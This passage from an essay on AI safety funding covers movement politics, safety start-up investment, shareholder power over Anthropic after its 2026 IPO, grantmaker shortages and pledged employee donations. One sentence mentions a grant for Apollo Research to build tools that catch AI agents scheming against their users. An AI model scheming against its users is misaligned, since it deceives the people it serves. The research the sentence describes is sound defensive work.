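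Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes a popular movement for this reason. He told Transformer that a campaign that tries to address everyone's concerns could drop existential risk. A ban on new data centres might attract supporters without being good policy. He thinks the field's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't address his objection, because he is worried about what negotiators give up when they write a law, not about how voters feel. The essay argues in response that existential risk already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so its advocates may need allies to get it into a law at all.

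Another fear is that mass attention would make AI safety a partisan cause. American climate policy suffered for decades after voters began to associate it with one party, and years of large protests have not produced the federal gun laws that campaigners want. A movement that attacks billionaires would probably appeal more to the left. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, was the first prominent national politician to visit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders had warned about AI for many years without seeking a popular following. If Republicans came to see AI safety as Sanders's issue, the field could lose the cross-party support that ControlAI built in Britain and that Horizon has tried to preserve in Congress.

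Staying quiet may not prevent this. OpenAI and its allies, including people close to the Trump administration, were already attacking the field's donors, fellows and reporters before there was any large movement. The public is less divided than politicians are. In a Gallup poll in October 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, a majority too large to come from one party. Campaigners could protect that agreement by recruiting conservative parents, farmers and church groups early, before the public associates the issue with the left. That work needs people those groups already trust, few of whom are likely to come through a programme in San Francisco.

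## What can investors and grantmakers do for AI safety?

Horizon, Tarbell and Kairos exist because funders paid for them. People who have money, or who manage other people's, can help AI safety in four ways. They can invest in companies that sell safety products, such as software that tests AI models for weaknesses. They can own shares in the companies that build AI and try to influence them through votes or board seats. They can also help founders start new organisations, or make grants. These activities need different people, because a venture capitalist looks for a company that can grow and repay its investors, while a grantmaker often looks for useful work that no customer will buy.

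### Companies that sell safety products

Seldon Lab runs an accelerator in San Francisco, a short programme that gives new companies money, advice and introductions in return for shares. Its first group included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon says the teams in this group together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with the AI companies xAI and Anthropic. It planned to take five to ten teams in its second round, from January to April 2026. It invited investors to hear from six of them on 16 April, including teams working on automatic cyber defence for critical infrastructure and new ways to control AI systems.

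Halcyon Futures is larger and combines a nonprofit, which makes grants and helps people start organisations, with a venture capital firm, Halcyon Ventures. In Founder Lodge's directory entry *Halcyon Futures*, founder Mike McCormick writes that in two years Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies and helped them raise over $300 million. Another directory, Granted AI, credits Halcyon Ventures with investments in at least 13 companies. An online profile, *Mike Mccormick*, lists Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which look for ways to make models misbehave, but it mixes the firm's investments with ones McCormick made earlier. The $300 million total is also a poor guide to what a typical company raised, because one or two large rounds could account for most of it.

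Ordinary investors buy shares in such companies too. Trent AI, a London start-up that finds security faults in AI agents and the code they write, raised $13 million in April 2026. Two general venture capital firms, LocalGlobe and Cambridge Innovation Capital, led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026). New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counted 54 investment rounds by AI safety companies between January 2024 and May 2026, worth about $1.43 billion. The yearly total rose from $369 million in 2024 to $626 million in 2025, and reached $439 million in the first five months of 2026. These figures are only a rough guide, because New Market Pitch sells market research and defines AI safety broadly. They also exclude companies that tried to raise money and failed.

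Businesses will pay a safety company to stop an AI agent from leaking their data, but hardly anyone will pay for a slightly lower chance of human extinction, because everyone benefits whether or not they paid. Seldon lists this among the likeliest ways its programme could fail, because some of its companies may drift away from the most important safety problems despite its guidance. It expects donors would then still get several competent teams building security tools, but those teams would do less to reduce the worst risks.

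### What does a million dollars add?

An investor who buys shares in a popular start-up may simply take another investor's place. On average, the funding she adds is:

expected funding added = amount invested × (1 − chance that the start-up would have raised it anyway)

If a start-up had a 90% chance of raising $1 million elsewhere, an investor who provides that million adds an expected $100,000 in funding. A $1 million grant to an equally good project with no other backer adds the full million, ten times as much.

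However, the investor may get her money back and can then give it away. The table compares a grant with three outcomes for the investment. The last column shows how much good a dollar given later would have to do, compared with a dollar given now, for the investment to match the grant.

| Use of $1 million | Funding added now | Money to give away later | Required value of a later dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
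| Grant to a project with no other backer | $1,000,000 | $0 | – |
| Start-up; investor doubles her money | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $0.45 |
| Start-up; investor gets her money back | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $0.90 |
| Start-up; investor loses half | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1.80 |

An investor who expects to double her money therefore does better than the grantmaker if later dollars are at least 45% as useful as today's. They may be less useful than that, because if AI advances quickly, safety work could matter much more in 2027 than in 2034, and by then new donors may have paid for the best projects.

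She could instead have put the million into an index fund and given away the proceeds. If the start-up doubled her money and the fund would have done the same, the start-up's extra $100,000 benefit cost her nothing. If the fund would have doubled her money but the start-up only returned her million, she gave up $1 million of later grants to add $100,000 now, which is a poor exchange unless the shares brought her influence.

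An investor's influence could easily be worth more than her funding. Suppose a company will spend $10 million, and an investor on its board makes it five percentage points more likely to spend the money on safety rather than something more profitable. That adds an expected $500,000 of safety work, five times the direct effect of her investment. Seldon claims to have influenced companies in several ways. Its co-founder Esben Kran says it helped companies register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. He also says it kept out an investor who might have had a 40% chance of wrecking one company's mission within two years.

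Kran made these claims on the funding site Manifund, after another user asked what difference Seldon had made. He said that at least $565,000 of the investment would not have happened without Seldon. If the true figure is near that minimum, the teams would have raised about 94% of their $10 million anyway. The example's assumption of 90% may therefore be realistic for start-ups that investors already like. Both figures come from Seldon itself, although Kran says Workshop Labs independently credited Seldon with making a funding round succeed.

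A company that has no product yet or works on an unfashionable problem is probably much less likely to get other funding. A safety-minded investor adds most by committing first, before general venture capitalists are interested. Seldon also has a good way to handle returns for its Manifund donors. If Seldon makes a profit, the donors' share goes into their Manifund accounts.

### Do shares bring influence over an AI developer?

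Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who also funds Tarbell, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The round raised $124 million and included Dustin Moskovitz, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that Tallinn told an Estonian newspaper he tries to invest in AI companies so that he can be present and talk to people. Such conversations leave little evidence, so nobody outside these companies can tell whether his presence changed any decisions.

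This kind of influence can also pass to someone else. In 2022, Alameda Research, the trading firm of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, led a $580 million round in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried was then one of effective altruism's main donors. He later went to prison for fraud, and in 2024 the estate of his exchange, FTX, sold its roughly 8% stake to institutional investors for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. These investors had no particular reason to share his views on AI safety.

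Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, which first sold them to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and that trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. But the new shareholders have almost no power. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can decide how to use it. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that they could not change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

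The co-founders also hold a majority of the votes on shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a proposal on AI risk can pass only if they agree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can appoint directors who would.

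Someone who wants to make Anthropic safer could therefore do far more as a trustee or director than as a shareholder, and neither role requires a career in AI research. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust should have five members with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

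Formal power over a board may still not be enough, as OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had no seat on it. When the directors dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, and other investors pressed for his return. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom had been about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave. The company could have been left with almost no staff. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board, including Helen Toner, who had once worked for Coefficient Giving.

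Anthropic's trust might face the same problem if it ever opposed the company's leaders. Thousands of employees now own valuable shares, and The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could pay for a pause of some months, but a long pause would put those commitments at risk, even if no shareholder could vote against it.

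Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to such worries on the day of the IPO in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and wrote that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic had also warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable work for the sake of its public purpose. That warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that the company misled them, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

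Shareholders at companies with ordinary voting rules can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, although most such votes in the United States do not bind the board. In 2024, the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. Both proposals failed, but each won more than a third of the votes. Managers may pay attention to a minority that large because it probably includes some big investment funds. Delaying a product would be a much larger request than reporting on ethical rules, and it would cost those funds money.

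When a founder controls the votes, shareholders may correctly identify a financial risk and still be unable to make the company act. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at the annual meetings of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

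### Did safety-minded investors speed up the race?

Some people think safety-minded investors should never have backed AI developers. Investors earn more when a company releases products sooner, and a new developer gives the others another reason to hurry. Tallinn told the Wall Street Journal that it was great to have a safety-focused company like Anthropic but that backing it was also "proliferation", meaning the spread of a technology he fears.

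The harm Tallinn and Moskovitz did by investing in Anthropic depends, like the benefit of the start-up investment, on whether other investors would have provided the money anyway. If so, the two hardly affected the AI race, and they gained a stake and some access while doing little harm. If nobody else would have, they helped create one of the leading AI developers. They can't claim full credit for making Anthropic possible and also argue that someone else would have funded it.

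People worried about AI risk led Anthropic's two early funding rounds, which raised $704 million before the release of ChatGPT made AI popular with investors. The timing makes it more plausible that their money mattered. But Anthropic's founders had been senior figures at OpenAI, and technology investors might well have backed them on terms less favorable to safety. The founders might also have stayed at OpenAI or joined Google, where they would have built powerful AI under another company's rules.

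Defenders of the investment can point to the work of Anthropic's safety staff, including the research on automated alignment, and to the profits. Tallinn invested about $60 million in Anthropic, and Forbes estimated his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the IPO price, about 260 times as much. CNBC's sources said he had not expected to make money. If he gives most of the money to AI safety, he could become one of the field's largest donors.

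The profits and the possible harm have the same cause, which weakens this argument. Tallinn's stake is worth billions because Anthropic grew into one of the biggest AI developers, and critics object to that growth. People who think the world mainly needs more time would not accept another fast competitor in exchange for $15 billion of safety research, but those who think advanced AI was coming anyway, and that the main question is who builds it and how carefully, might gladly accept.

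The worry that safety research makes AI easier to sell also applies to safety products. Investors can reduce this risk by choosing products that reveal dangers, such as independent tests, over products that mainly make AI more convenient. The distinction is imperfect, since developers can also use a good test to find what to fix.

### Helping founders start organisations

Investors in safety companies often help to create them. Halcyon gives founders seed money, introduces them to possible co-founders, sits on boards and helps with daily operations. It has also advised more than 100 people on moving into AI safety. Catalyze Impact, one of the seven non-research programmes that Kairos counted, helps people start AI safety organisations, in part by matching them with co-founders. Constellation and BlueDot also have incubators. Some organisations start outside incubators, as Apollo Research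 did at MATS.

No solid data show that AI safety lacks founders. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek found only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information, and she knew of no incubator that had published anything about a shortage of promising applicants. She guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few achieve much. She suspects the field could use more founders, but thinks it may already have enough and give them too little support.

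Seldon's experience fits either view. It says one of the main risks to its programme is not attracting enough strong applicants, because potential founders may take jobs at AI companies instead. Its second round had six teams, near the bottom of the five to ten it had planned. That could mean few good founders applied, or that Seldon had high standards or limited money. Incubators could show which explanation is right by publishing how many applicants met their standards and how many places they left empty.

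Even if enough people want to start organisations, incubators may turn away those who would run them well. Zurek argues that founders usually need a reputation to get funding, and that in AI safety people mostly earn one through research fellowships. An experienced manager with a good plan may therefore lose out to a researcher who has never run anything. She also suspects that people who devote their careers to reducing risk don't like taking risks. An incubator could address the first problem by pairing managers from other fields with researchers, so that neither needs both kinds of experience.

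McCormick came from outside AI safety. Before founding Halcyon, he was a partner at a venture capital firm that managed more than $1 billion, according to MATS's *Mike McCormick*. Finn Metz, who founded Seldon with Kran, also worked in venture capital and private equity. Kran had already co-founded Apart Research, which organises research sprints. Judging a young company's finances takes practice that few AI safety researchers have, so experience from other fields clearly helps in this part of AI safety.

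### Thirty to sixty people decide on the grants

Julian Hazell, who works at the Astralis Foundation and previously made grants at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average. A grantmaker who chose projects 10% better than the next candidate for the job would then add the equivalent of $500,000 to $1 million a year.

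The benefit is larger if good projects would otherwise get nothing. Hazell says grantmaking teams are so short of time that they often pass over promising opportunities. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, has written that when his team isn't doing something people wish it would, it's likely because nobody has had time to think about it. Both have worked for the organisation they describe, and neither has published a list of the missed opportunities, so outsiders can't judge how good they were.

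More than half, and probably well over half, of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, so the field's funding depends heavily on one organisation's judgement and public image. Zurek notes that Coefficient Giving avoids whole categories of projects because of constraints on how it positions itself. People with good ideas in those categories have few other funders to approach.

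Other funders are much smaller or depend on a few donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Tallinn's money, gave Seldon $53,000. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI companies. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects sharing more than $5 million, including one in which Apollo Research is building tools to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The grants average less than $500,000, and a critic of AI companies might hesitate to take money from their association.

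When Coefficient Giving dropped the name Open Philanthropy in November 2025, it set up separate funds for subjects such as AI safety and invited contributions from people who give at least $250,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Busy donors who contribute benefit from its research, but they leave the choice of projects with the same small team. The field could therefore gain many donors while adding few new opinions about what to fund.

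### How much experience does a grantmaker need?

Sources differ on how much experience people need before entering grantmaking. 80,000 Hours recommends first becoming an excellent generalist in a particular field, for example by doing technical safety work and then managing a team at an AI company. Probably Good, another careers organisation, also treats grantmaking as a move from another career. But Hazell's job at Coefficient Giving was his first full-time one in AI safety after graduate school, and Mendel says even junior grantmakers can help develop his team's strategy.

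Both kinds of advice may be right for different tasks. A new graduate can check a budget, call references and read the research behind an application. Deciding whether a whole line of work deserves $20 million probably takes years of experience in the field. Small teams often ask the same person to do both.

The argument is sharpest in policy, where critics say that grantmakers have rarely done any advocacy themselves and so may not recognise a good campaign. One such grantmaker gave Zurek three reasons for hiring people without that experience. First, experienced people usually do more good by staying in their present jobs. Second, applicants with both experience and commitment are rare, and a committed young person can learn. Third, advocates get little reliable feedback about which of their efforts worked, and often disagree, so experience teaches less than one might expect. Zurek notes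 that this person had entered grantmaking early in their career.

The point about feedback also applies to young grantmakers. If an advocate can't learn from ten years of campaigns, a grantmaker will learn even less from reading reports about them. Advocates also know many things that don't depend on measuring final results, such as which committee handles a bill, what a competent lobbyist costs, and whether an applicant really has the contacts they claim. Foundations could get much of this knowledge without hiring a senior advocate, by paying several to review policy applications for a few days a year. The reviewers would have to stay out of decisions about their own organisations and rivals, which is awkward in a small field but no harder than managing conflicts of interest at an academic journal.

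Coefficient Giving has struggled to find good candidates for its programmes. In 2023, Asya Bergal, then involved with the Long-Term Future Fund, described a similar shortage of capacity there, made worse because its managers soon moved on. Even so, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. Zurek guesses that much faster growth would lower the quality of decisions, though none of the foundations has said so.

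### How much could Anthropic's staff give?

Anthropic's IPO could make the shortage of grantmakers much worse. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, estimates the other parts of the potential charitable funding. The co-founders' figure uses the IPO price of $83 a share, while the estimate for the Public Benefit Fund assumes about $95.

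| Source of donations | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | The co-founders |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | The employees |
| Anthropic's matching donations | $53 billion | The employees, whose gifts Anthropic matches |

Most of this money will probably go to other causes. Anthropic's first commitment through the Public Benefit Fund is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and it has ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Advocacy groups will therefore need other funders. The employees are a more likely source of funding for AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of their money would go to AI safety research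 and to organisations linked to effective altruism, which also supports global health and animal welfare.

If a tenth of the employees' pledges and matching donations went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $760 million a year, probably more than all its philanthropic funding today. If each grantmaker distributed $5 million to $10 million a year, the field would need roughly 75 to 150 more grantmakers. Fewer could be enough if donors made a few very large grants, but large grants favour established organisations over new ones.

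The money will arrive gradually. Anthropic let employees sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, but they cannot sell most of the rest for up to 180 days, until about May 2027. Many employees will then put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors tax relief immediately but let them choose charities years later. The company gives $1 for every dollar newer employees donate and $3 for every dollar from those who joined earlier, but the final total depends on the share price and on whether people keep their promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth.

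About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company has 5,300 employees, so $23 billion in pledges would average nearly $9 million per participant, though early employees will have far more than recent ones. Many of these donors have full-time jobs and have never made a large grant, so they will need advisers as well as foundations. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, said his relationships with philanthropic advisers might matter more than those with the few Anthropic employees he had met. An adviser who understands AI safety and can explain a charity's weaknesses to a busy engineer could direct millions of dollars without working for a foundation.

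These donors would add many new decision-makers to a field that depends on one foundation but, like Moskovitz and Tallinn, they would have ties to Anthropic. Many safety organisations test Anthropic's models, advise governments on how to regulate the company, or train reporters who cover it. If these organisations come to rely on donations from Anthropic's employees, they will have a reason to be lenient with the company even if no donor asks them to. An organisation could limit the problem by capping the share of its budget that comes from people with a stake in any one developer.

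The field's income would also rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and then fell with the rest of the market. Effective altruist charities learned from the collapse of FTX not to count on a single fortune, so they could keep reserves and wait to hire until donors have sold their shares. Gifts from other companies' staff would reduce this risk a little. OpenAI held rounds of share donations in 2021 and 2022 and opened another to current and former employees in November 2025, about 18 months late, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). But if investors lost confidence in AI, both companies' shares would probably fall.
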